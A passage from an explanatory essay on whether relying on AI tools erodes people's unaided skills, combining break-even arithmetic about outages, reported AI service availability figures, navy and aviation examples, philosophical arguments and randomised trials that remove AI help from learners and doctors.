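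- Before reliance: 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.897
- After reliance: 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.9425

The traveller has lost two thirds of their unaided capability, yet their expected capability has gone up. Reliance adds 0.05 when the app works and subtracts 0.40 when it fails. If q is the probability that the app works, the two effects balance when 0.05q = 0.40(1 − q), or q ≈ 0.889. Reliance therefore lowers expected capability only if the app fails more than one time in nine, and few people would keep using an app that failed that often.

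This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of reliance, because the rise from 90% to 95% came from a better app, and the traveller didn't have to forget anything to get it. A traveller who used the improved app and also kept up the language would score 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.9465. Forgetting therefore lowers the score by 0.004, or four conversations in every thousand. It causes some loss at any availability below 100%, but the loss is small if all conversations matter equally.

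If moments when the app fails matter *w* times as much as other moments, reliance does more harm than good once 0.40 × 0.01 × *w* exceeds 0.05 × 0.99, that is, when *w* is above about 12.4.

High stakes alone don't raise w. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is an emergency that matters 500 times as much as an ordinary one. If the app fails in 1% of emergencies and 1% of other conversations, w is 1, because emergencies make up the same share of the failures as of the successes. If it instead fails in 20% of emergencies, perhaps because an earthquake has overloaded the phone network, w rises to about 7.7 and relying on the app is still worthwhile. If it fails in half of them, w is about 20 and relying on it is clearly not worthwhile. Anyone estimating w therefore has to find out whether the tool tends to fail when its user most needs it.

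Failures that hit everyone at once also raise w, because people lose their tools and their helpers at the same time. Suppose 200 foreigners in a town each need one conversation a day at the town hall, whose interpreters can handle ten a day, and each person's app has an availability of 99%. If the apps fail independently, about two people a day need an interpreter, and almost all of them get one. If the apps all fail on the same days, each app's availability is still 99%, but on those days 200 people need an interpreter and 190 don't get one.

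On the other hand, w falls when people can wait, which depends on how long the tool is down and what they need it for. An app that is down 1% of the time might stop for 36 seconds every hour, which the traveller would hardly notice, or for three and a half days once a year. A flat-hunter can put off a viewing until tomorrow, but not an allergic reaction.

### How often AI services fail

AI companies publish availability figures for their services. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives about 99.05% for Claude's API, the interface that other companies' software uses, over the 90 days to late April 2026, which is substandard for business software. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day figures in early September of 99.4% for the Claude website and 99.64% for ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% for ChatGPT between December 2025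 and March 2026. The last column below shows, based on the traveller's scores, how much more a failure would have to matter before reliance became a loss.

| Service | Availability | Hours lost in 90 days | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20 | 13 |
| Claude website, to early September 2026 | 99.4% | 13 | 21 |
| ChatGPT, to early September 2026 | 99.64% | 8 | 35 |
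| ChatGPT, December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 2 | 139 |

Small changes in availability move the break-even point a great deal, and the point also depends on whose availability is measured. In late August, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36% availability for the Claude website and 100% for the version it runs for governments. OpenAI warns that its figures are averages across models and subscription types, so a particular customer may have higher or lower availability.

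The traveller's q is the probability that the whole chain works, which none of these figures gives. If the service is up 99.4% of the time, the phone has charge 98% of the time and there is a signal 97% of the time, and these are independent, then q is about 94.5%. Relying on the app then becomes a loss once w exceeds 2.1, which is easy to imagine for someone who needs it mostly for doctors and landlords.

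Availability may also be getting worse. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes an analysis of American users' complaints about four AI apps. Days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Some of this increase may come from user growth, since a busier service draws more complaints when it fails.

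On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and Grok's owner a failure at its Memphis computing centre. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

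### What people did during outages

An outage is a useful natural experiment. People who choose to use AI differ in many ways from people who don't, but an outage takes the tool away from keen and reluctant users alike, at a time they didn't choose.

*AIDA* (2026) presents a registry of AI outages and uses it to study people who write trading bots for blockchains. Releases of new bots fell by about a third when AI services failed, and rebounded on the third day. The drop remained after allowing for same-day failures at cloud computing companies, which could have slowed the work directly. The number of people releasing blockchain programs of any kind, most of which do no trading, did not fall. So the developers were presumably still working but releasing fewer new trading bots.

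Bots that were already running kept trading throughout the outage. When AI is unavailable, it can't help with new work, but people keep what it has already made for them. The traveller, for example, can still read a lease that the app translated last month.

The one-third drop in bot developers' output depends both on how many of them use AI and on how much those users can do without it, so it doesn't show that developers can do two thirds of their usual work without AI. If a share *s* of developers use AI, and each of them keeps a fraction *r* of their normal output when it fails, total output drops by s(1 − r). The drop would be one third if all developers used AI and lost a third of their output, or if only a third used AI and stopped work altogether when it failed. The rebound on the third day suggests that some developers waited for AI to return.

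Evidence from the stock market is ambiguous in the same way. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) examined ChatGPT outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* According to SMU, where Cheng and Lin work, trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages in 2023. Investors were clearly using ChatGPT, but a person who trades less during an outage may have lost an ability or may have been spared some bad trades.

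A longer interruption came in the spring of 2023, when Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the ban, especially among analysts with a technical background and those whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use. *Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, found that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian software developers' work, although they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced developers improved. ChatGPT was only a few months old then, and novices may have been accepting code they couldn't check, so this result is weak evidence about developers who now leave much of their programming to AI.

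These results show what people can do without a tool they have come to use, but not how much of the shortfall is deskilling, because nobody knows how the same people would have done if they had never adopted it. To find that out, researchers have to test people before they start using the tool.

### Sextants and autopilots

The US Navy adopted a tool, dropped the skill it replaced, and later wanted the skill back. The skill was celestial navigation, which means working out a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. In good conditions it is accurate to within a mile or two, which is enough in mid-ocean but not in a narrow channel. The tool was the Global Positioning System (GPS), which uses satellites to give a position to within a few metres in any weather.

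According to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000, and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. The Academy began teaching it again in the summer of 2015. Michigan Public (2016) describes an instructor asking a class of 20 midshipmen who had ever found their position from the stars. One raised her hand hesitantly and another wavered.

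Fear of enemies jamming or hacking GPS played a part in the decision. Arneson adds that such attacks are not the most likely reason for navigation systems to fail, since equipment also wears out, loses power or loses its satellites. But attacks raise w the most, because an enemy would jam GPS during a battle and for every ship in the area, while a worn-out receiver can fail when little is at stake.

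The Academy's remedy was to add only three hours of celestial navigation to an existing course, with slides, homework and a test. Nearly 600 midshipmen also get some practice each summer on training vessels, but the classroom hours are probably too few to give anyone a usable fallback. A critic writing for the U.S. Naval Institute called them a brief introduction, and complained that on the Coast Guard's largest ships, which are supposed to maintain the skill, most sextants are handled more for the annual inventory than by the officers on watch. A ship's officers may lack a skill even when it is on the syllabus.

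Aviation regulators reached a similar conclusion about flying by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines in a safety alert that it had found an increase in manual handling errors when it analysed accidents, incidents and normal flights. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, and warned that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The European regulator gave similar advice the same year, and the FAA published fuller guidance in 2022.

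The danger is greatest when whatever disables the autopilot also makes the aircraft hard to fly. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, at night and near storms. The autopilot disconnected, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

An increase in errors doesn't show which skills have faded. In a 2014 study, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and three colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered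 more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before their years of automated flying, so the study can't measure how much skill they had lost. It suggests that an airline could satisfy the regulator with hours of hand-flying and leave these weaker thinking skills unpractised.

### Does losing the stars matter if you have GPS?

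In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite verdict on the Navy's example. They write that losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining access to GPS is deskilling but does not reduce empowerment.

On their definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition doesn't involve bits. Losing a skill disempowers someone only when the skill is integral to perceiving accurately, judging authentically or acting on their values. A sailor with GPS knows where the ship is and can take it where they want to go, so losing the skill of navigating without GPS has not disempowered them.

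The Navy measures something different from Sharma and colleagues. The Navy wants to know whether a ship could find its way in all the conditions it might meet, including the loss of GPS. Sharma and colleagues say their definition "concerns outcomes, not capacities", and ask whether a person sees, judges and acts well in their actual situation. In the formula's terms, Sharma and colleagues look at a moment when the tool is working, while the Navy also looks at U.

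Their method made that choice almost unavoidable. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and for privacy reasons they examined each conversation separately. Because a conversation with Claude exists only if Claude was working at the time, such data can show a user being misled but not what the same user would do during an outage.

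The sextant can still matter on their own definition. If an enemy jams GPS, the screen shows no position and the officer knows something is wrong. If the enemy spoofs it by sending false signals, the screen may show a wrong position that looks normal. The officer then has an inaccurate belief about reality, and a star sight is one of the few ways to discover the error. So the verdict that nothing is lost holds only if GPS is both available and correct.

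Likewise, forgetting the language does not count as disempowering for the traveller as long as the app translates faithfully. But a traveller who has forgotten too much will not notice when the app turns a landlord's "perhaps" into "yes", so the lost skill was integral to accurate perception, at least in those conversations.

Some of the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues found is closer to harmful deskilling on any view. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word, without learning to manage the conversation themselves. Others regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me". The AI was working in these cases, so having a backup would not have helped.

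### Skills one needs even when nothing breaks

The fallback argument gives no reason to keep a skill if its replacement never fails. Several philosophers think some skills are worth keeping even then. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, applies the idea to moral skills, which she considers necessary for practical wisdom and good character. Her examples include automated weapons, new media and social robots. She thinks technology could also improve moral skills, but that market and cultural forces were not pushing it in that direction.

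The formula fits moral skills awkwardly. If a machine gives someone good advice on comforting a grieving friend, A may be high and q close to 1, but the friend may have wanted comfort from someone who understood what to say. In that case, the aided score measures the wrong thing, and no value of w will correct it.

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) distinguishes skills from *capacities*. Skills are expertise in particular activities, such as basket-weaving, coding or navigating. Losing them may be harmless, since people have always dropped old skills and learned new ones. The core capacities are those for knowing, creating, forming relationships and exercising one's will. Ferdman holds that a good human life partly consists in using them well, so losing them is always a cause for worry. Ferdman compares this to climbing Everest, where the value comes from the climbing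 and a helicopter ride to the top would not provide it.

Ferdman therefore agrees with Sharma and colleagues about navigation. Language is harder to classify as a skill or a core capacity. Vocabulary and grammar look like skills, while getting to know the neighbours draws on a core capacity, and the traveller has been practising both in the same conversations. The traveller can use Ferdman's distinction to decide what to worry about, but it gives an assessor no easy way to test for it.

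Ferdman also denies that deskilling is mainly a failure of individual effort. People develop capacities slowly, by practising with others who show them how and teach them to value what they are learning. An environment that offers few occasions for this is *capacity-hostile*, and people would need the willpower of a "virtuous superhero" to keep their capacities there. A washing machine does no harm, because it removes drudgery and leaves plenty else to do. Ferdman worries about AI assistants that take over writing, searching, planning and deciding all at once, so that their users get used to following plans and stop making their own. Ferdman quotes Bainbridge on the need for regular use, and extends the point from the control room to ordinary life.

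If that is right, a person's fallback capability also depends on what other people practise. A traveller who wants to keep up the language needs neighbours who still expect to talk to foreigners, and a midshipman who wants to learn the sextant needs an instructor who can use one. Telling individuals to practise is therefore poor advice once a skill has become rare. Ferdman cites growing evidence that over-reliance on AI erodes critical thinking, but accepts that handing over planning does not cause this harm if it lets people exercise their capacities in other activities.

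*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) combines this kind of concern with the fear that tools will fail. It holds that people should not lose the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy, such as making informed decisions about one's life and taking part in democracy. One of its four arguments relies on the example of an electromagnetic pulse, which can knock out electronic equipment over a wide area. People who could not make decisions without AI would certainly struggle after a pulse. But people would also urgently need first aid, map-reading and mental arithmetic, which have little to do with autonomy. The fear of tool failure and the value of autonomy therefore support keeping overlapping but different sets of skills.

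### Cheaper ways to prepare

Even someone who accepts the fallback argument may doubt that people should practise, because practice takes time and the formula shows how little it can add. Suppose the traveller has 30 conversations a week and, by studying for two hours a week, could keep their unaided score at 60% rather than 20%. If the app is available 99% of the time, it fails in about 16 conversations a year, and the traveller would manage about 6 more of these with the extra skill. Each of those 6 takes about 17 hours of study. The study may be worthwhile if one of them is with an ambulance crew, but few people would do that much to be able to order in a restaurant.

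The traveller could do better by practising only what would matter in an emergency. Learning twenty sentences about allergies, pain and addresses would hardly raise the unaided score, since they come up so rarely, but it would remove much of the danger. Regulators similarly make pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of studying the language more fully, since a traveller who knows it catches some of the app's mistakes while the app is working.

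A second tool is often a better backup than a skill. Suppose the traveller spends a few minutes installing a smaller translation model on the phone that works without a network, handles 80% of conversations and is available 99% of the time. Even after forgetting most of the language, the traveller would handle about 79% of conversations when the main app failed. Expected capability would be 0.948, slightly more than the 0.9465 of the traveller who studied.

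This works only if the two tools fail independently. The September figures put ChatGPT's downtime at 0.36% and Claude's at 0.6%. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once for less than three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September alone, both had problems at the same time for at least 93 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the outages did not affect every user, but it shows how misleading an assumption of independence can be. Customers can seldom see what two services share. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic rents computing capacity from the company behind Grok. Some people also speculated that users leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT.

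Notebookcheck therefore recommends a model on one's own device, which is weaker than the large online models but keeps working when they are unavailable. It still needs a charged battery. A paper phrasebook doesn't, and a memorized sentence can be used even if the phrasebook is lost. Human skill is usually worse than a good second tool, but it has the advantage of failing for different reasons. Ticong advises companies to temporarily remove the main model and see whether employees can finish the same task. This test directly measures fallback capability with the backups people actually have.

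A group can also keep a skill that most of its members lose. In 2011, four years before the Academy resumed its classes, the Navy restored celestial training for the navigators and assistant navigators of its surface warships, according to Ocean Navigator. This makes sense because a ship needs only one good position, no matter who works it out. Most societies treat surgery the same way, relying on some people to learn it rather than expecting everyone to.

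The specialists have to be within reach, and there have to be enough of them when everyone needs them at once. They also need successors. If a navy trains two navigators per ship and gives them no reason to use the sextant, the skill may die out without anyone deciding to drop it. Ferdman's point about teachers applies more strongly to a small group, because one retirement can remove a large share of the group's knowledge.

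When only a few specialists have a skill, the group's average score can also be a poor guide to how well it would cope if a tool failed. A warship may have 300 people on board and only two who can use a sextant. The crew's average score for celestial navigation would be close to zero, yet the ship could still find its way home without GPS. For translation, the average can overstate how well a group would cope, because the person who needs help may be far from anyone who can give it, as when a traveller is in a hospital at three in the morning and the interpreters are asleep across town.

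## Experiments that give people AI help and then remove it

Unlike outages, a three-stage experiment can show how people would have done if they had never relied on the tool. Researchers test everyone alone, randomly assign them to work on similar tasks with or without AI, then test everyone alone again.

The people who work without AI are the *control group*. Suppose a traveller who handles 60% of conversations alone spends a year abroad with the translation app, and then handles 65% alone. If similar travellers without the app reach 75%, because they had to talk to people all year, the app has left the traveller 10 points lower than they would otherwise have been. Comparing travellers only with their own earlier scores would show deskilling but miss this failure to gain skill, so a control group is needed to measure both. Most of the trials below study learners, so they mainly measure skill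 that people failed to gain.

Psychologists who study teaching distinguish performance during practice from *learning*, the change that remains afterwards. A pupil who copies a correct answer has performed well but may have learned nothing. AI can therefore improve pupils' performance during a lesson while reducing how much they learn, and only a test without AI can detect the reduced learning.

That test can measure things other than skill. People who have had answers on demand for ten minutes may be startled when the answers stop, or may not feel like doing by hand what a machine did in a second. Their scores would then fall even if they knew as much as before. Whether this is a problem depends on the experiment's purpose. An assessor who wants to know fallback capability should probably leave the surprise in, but one who wants to know whether people have lost a skill, or failed to gain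 one, has to reduce it, perhaps by paying for correct answers or by taking something away from the control group at the same moment.

### Fractions with a chatbot in the sidebar

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems, from 3/5 + 1/4 up to sums with three steps. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of them and the control group 74%.

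This gap is hard to trust because of how Liu and colleagues excluded people. To remove participants who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but participants in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group, about a quarter, and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If a quarter of the AI group were equally weak, about 44 of them stayed in. If those 44 had solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 75%, and the gap would disappear. They probably solved some, so this is an extreme case, but the first trial can't establish much by itself.

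Liu and colleagues designed the second trial to avoid this problem. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded only people who failed all three or failed the attention check. This removed similar shares of the two groups, 12% and 13%. The control group also got a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost the chatbot. The gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%, but was still larger than chance would easily explain. The gap was bigger in a third trial, which used reading questions from SAT practice material.

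| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped persisting. In the second trial, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. Skipping can explain only part of the gap in correct answers. In the first trial, the AI group skipped 9 more problems in every hundred than the control group and solved 17 fewer. Even if the AI group could have solved all 9 of those problems, a gap of 8 would remain. The same calculation leaves roughly half the gap unexplained in the other two trials.

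Some of that remaining half may still reflect low effort, because people can try half-heartedly without pressing "skip". The AI group had been told in the instructions that the chatbot would be missing for some problems, though not which ones, so its removal was only partly a surprise. But everyone received the same fee however many problems they solved, so nobody had much reason to work hard after the chatbot was removed.

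At the end of the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who said they had mainly taken answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so these results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it, solved 89%, more than the control group. A chatbot they ignored can't have caused that, so they were probably more able or more diligent to begin with. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints. The three groups did about equally well on the opening problems, but those were only three easy sums, so a real difference might not have shown up.

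### A tutor that keeps the answer back

Liu and colleagues let people choose between answers and hints. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues came closer to testing the difference by assigning school classes to one or the other. The study involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each 90-minute mathematics session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised on set problems and took a closed-book exam with a question similar to each practice problem.

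The classes differed only in the practice period. Control pupils had their notes and textbook. A second group had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to the language model GPT-4. Its instructions were to act as a tutor, but it would give an answer if asked. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with teachers' notes on common mistakes, the correct solutions, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

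Control pupils averaged 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised this by 14 points and GPT Tutor by 36. In the exam, about half an hour later, control pupils averaged 32%. Pupils who had used GPT Base scored 5 points (about a sixth) lower, while those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group.

Lost motivation is a less likely explanation here, because both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades. But grading the practice also rewarded pupils for copying, which may have made matters worse. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?"

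GPT Base was also right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it about each practice problem ten times. Its errors of logic, the more common kind, lowered pupils' practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main problem was that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch, rather than that its mistakes taught them the wrong method.

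GPT Tutor differed from the other chatbot by giving hints and by having the correct solutions, so the trial can't show which difference protected the exam scores. The exam also came right after practice, and the results from one school may not hold at others. Still, the trial is strong evidence that two versions of the same model can lead to different unaided scores, because the school had assigned pupils to these classrooms at random.

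Adults learning a skill for work can show a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz taken straight afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. Wu, Belem and colleagues note in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) that the AI group's weaknesses included reading code and finding bugs, but that some ways of working with the assistant preserved learning.

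Programmers need these skills to check what an AI has written. The trial had only 52 participants, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points. It also covered only the learning of one library in one sitting, so it provides little evidence about whether experienced programmers forget how to program.

### Doctors on the days without AI

Evidence about people who already have a skill is scarcer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors in Poland who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

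In late 2021, the doctors' four clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

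Surprise can't explain the drop, since the doctors could see whether the AI was running. But the study has no control group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter might have caused it. One such change was a heavier workload. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took.

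The results on days with AI give another reason for doubt. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Yet these doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance. If it isn't, either AI made the doctors less careful even while they were using it, or something else lowered detection that winter, presumably on the AI-free days too. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

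The measured uplift also depends on when the doctors are tested without AI. The percentage with AI was 2.9 points higher than on the AI-free days, but 3.1 points lower than before the same doctors had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the no-AI arm used AI on other days and had become worse without it.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. The doctors had an average of 27 years' experience, so even if the drop was real, they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If they lost a habit of attention instead, it might come back faster than lost knowledge would, but the study didn't follow them after the AI was permanently removed. They also seem to have missed mostly less advanced growths, since the average number of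 advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

### Predicting the unaided score from the aided one

Many employers and teachers see only work that people have done with AI. If they could estimate people's unaided scores from that work, they would save the time it takes to test people without AI. Wu and colleagues tested how well such estimates work, using logic puzzles in which a person has to put six objects in the right order from five clues.

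The 124 participants, all graduates, solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again. The "AI" was a button that showed where one object belonged. Each press cost a small part of the money a participant could earn, and one group paid more per press than another. The score was the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute.

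People who never pressed the button, including the whole control group, improved with practice from 2.0 objects per minute to 3.9. The average gain was 1.95 for the control group, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. Without a control group, cheap help would have appeared to improve people's skill a lot. The gap between 1.95 and 1.32 is only weak evidence that cheap help did harm, because a difference that size could fairly easily arise by chance. At the end, the cheap-help group was as accurate as the others but slower.

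Wu and colleagues then used one formula to predict each person's final score from their score in the middle phase. The formula overestimated the final scores of people who had pressed the button by 0.22 objects per minute and underestimated everyone else's by 0.15. Two people with the same score in the middle phase could therefore expect different scores when working alone, depending on whether they had pressed the button. The result doesn't show that every aided score is too high, because a single formula that overestimates one group has to underestimate the other.

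To study how skill changed, Wu and colleagues fitted a *latent-ability model*. Ability is latent in that nobody observes it directly. A quick, accurate solver may be able or may have had a lucky run, so the model treats accuracy and speed as two imperfect signs of the same thing. If θ₁ is a person's ability in the first phase, then

accuracy = average accuracy + θ₁ + noise

log of response time = average log time − θ₁ + noise

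The minus sign is there because able people take less time. The final phase has the same two equations with a new ability, θ₃. The change between the two, δ, depends on where the person started and how much they worked things out for themselves:

θ₃ = θ₁ + δ

δ = α₀ + α₁θ₁ + α₂(solo share) + individual variation

*Solo share* is the fraction of the middle phase that a person spent working before asking for help. Wu and colleagues put their measures on a common scale, on which average ability at the start is 0 and a typical spread is 1. They estimated α₀ at 0.67, α₁ at −0.53 and α₂ at 0.125. At an average solo share, a person of average ability therefore gained 0.67, someone who started one unit below average gained 1.20 (0.67 + 0.53), and someone who started one unit above gained 0.14 (0.67 − 0.53). A solo share one unit higher was associated with a further gain of 0.125.

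That last figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.002 to 0.246. People who like thinking may also both ask for less help and learn faster. When Wu and colleagues replaced solo share with the number of requests, it predicted nothing, and they conclude that thinking for oneself matters more than how often one asks. This is plausible, but everyone who never asked for help, including the whole control group, had a solo share of 100%. So α₂ partly reflects differences between users and non-users, as well as between thoughtful and hasty users.

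Both abilities in this model are unaided. The model leaves out how well people did in the middle phase, so it doesn't measure how good they are at working with AI. Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann estimate that separately in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025). They use item response theory, a method common in standardised testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. They give each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. A single ability would have been enough if AI gave everyone the same uplift, but in data from 667 people the two were distinct. People who were better at seeing things from others' point of view did better with AI, but no better alone.

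In one study, AI help raised people's scores in a board game but had no reliable effect on their scores when they later played alone. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people finish partly played games of Othello, in which players capture each other's discs on a board of 64 squares. In the first game, 111 people could consult an AI that had access to the best move, and 100 others played alone. Everyone then played two more games alone. The AI group finished the first game with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for the others. In the later games, the AI group averaged a quarter of a disc more, a difference well within chance.

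Li and colleagues then compared aided and unaided scores for the 97 people in the AI group who had finished every game. They used a rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They found ρ = −0.307. Choosing the best aided players for a match without AI would probably produce a slightly worse team than choosing players at random.

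The conversations suggest why. One participant asked "where?!", then "now?" four times, and finished in 68 seconds. That person won the first game with 33 discs but averaged only 24 alone. Another asked about general principles and never requested a move. This participant lost the first game badly, with 19 discs, but then averaged 36 alone, among the best results in the study. Because the AI could supply the best move, the aided score largely measured how willing people were to copy it.

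Across the whole AI group, people who asked for moves more often did better with AI and worse without it. Those who explained their own reasoning more often did better without AI, and those who explained it in at least 40% of their messages also beat the group that had never had AI, by 1.8 discs a game. Li and colleagues call these associations, since people who explain their reasoning may just be paying closer attention to the board.

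People's own impressions are not a safe substitute for a test either. Li and colleagues found that the AI group felt more successful in the unaided games than the control group, although both played about equally well. In Turkey, pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it, although they had done no better than the control group.

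### When unaided skill improved

Using AI can also make people better at working without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. The rest could use only ordinary sources, such as a search engine and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a short test without any of these tools, and a longer one about a week later.

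The students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 points more on the first test than the control group, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their later essays, which they wrote without AI, were also clearer and more relevant to the question. Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of that gain.

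Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the trials with fractions and school mathematics. People get better at fractions by doing them, and a chatbot that does them takes away the practice. Students who know nothing about gene editing first need someone to explain it, and these students used AI most often for explanations. Those with AI also spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Incentives may have mattered as well, since every correct answer earned a ticket in a cash lottery.

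Contractor and Reyes used a language model to help sort students by whether their chat logs showed them working with the AI or having it do the work. About half had worked with it and about a third had handed the work over. The students who handed the work over wrote much better first essays than the control group, by about half a standard deviation, which would move a middling essay to roughly the 70th percentile. A week later, without AI, their essays were no better than the control group's, and their advantage on the knowledge tests had shrunk and might have been chance. The students who had mainly asked for explanations kept most of their gain in test scores. Like the people who took hints in Liu and colleagues' trial, the students had chosen how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

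Other studies also found improvement. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics*, gave 274 people either hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with tutors' hints. Contractor and Reyes cite two smaller bodies of evidence on retention, in which people who had used AI did better at writing cover letters a day later and at modifying computer code a week later.

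Some evidence also comes from a workplace study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which customer-support agents received suggested replies from an AI. When the system went down, agents who had used it for some time still dealt with customers faster than before they got it. The suggestions were based on the habits of the company's best agents, so other agents may have learned those habits by using them.

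Contractor and Reyes consider their results alongside those of 13 other randomised experiments and report an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, which is modest but useful. The results vary widely, with losses tending to appear where the AI could do the practice for the learner and gains where it acted as a coach. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular chatbot will affect a particular pupil. In Contractor and Reyes's own trial, the students with the weakest academic records gained very little.

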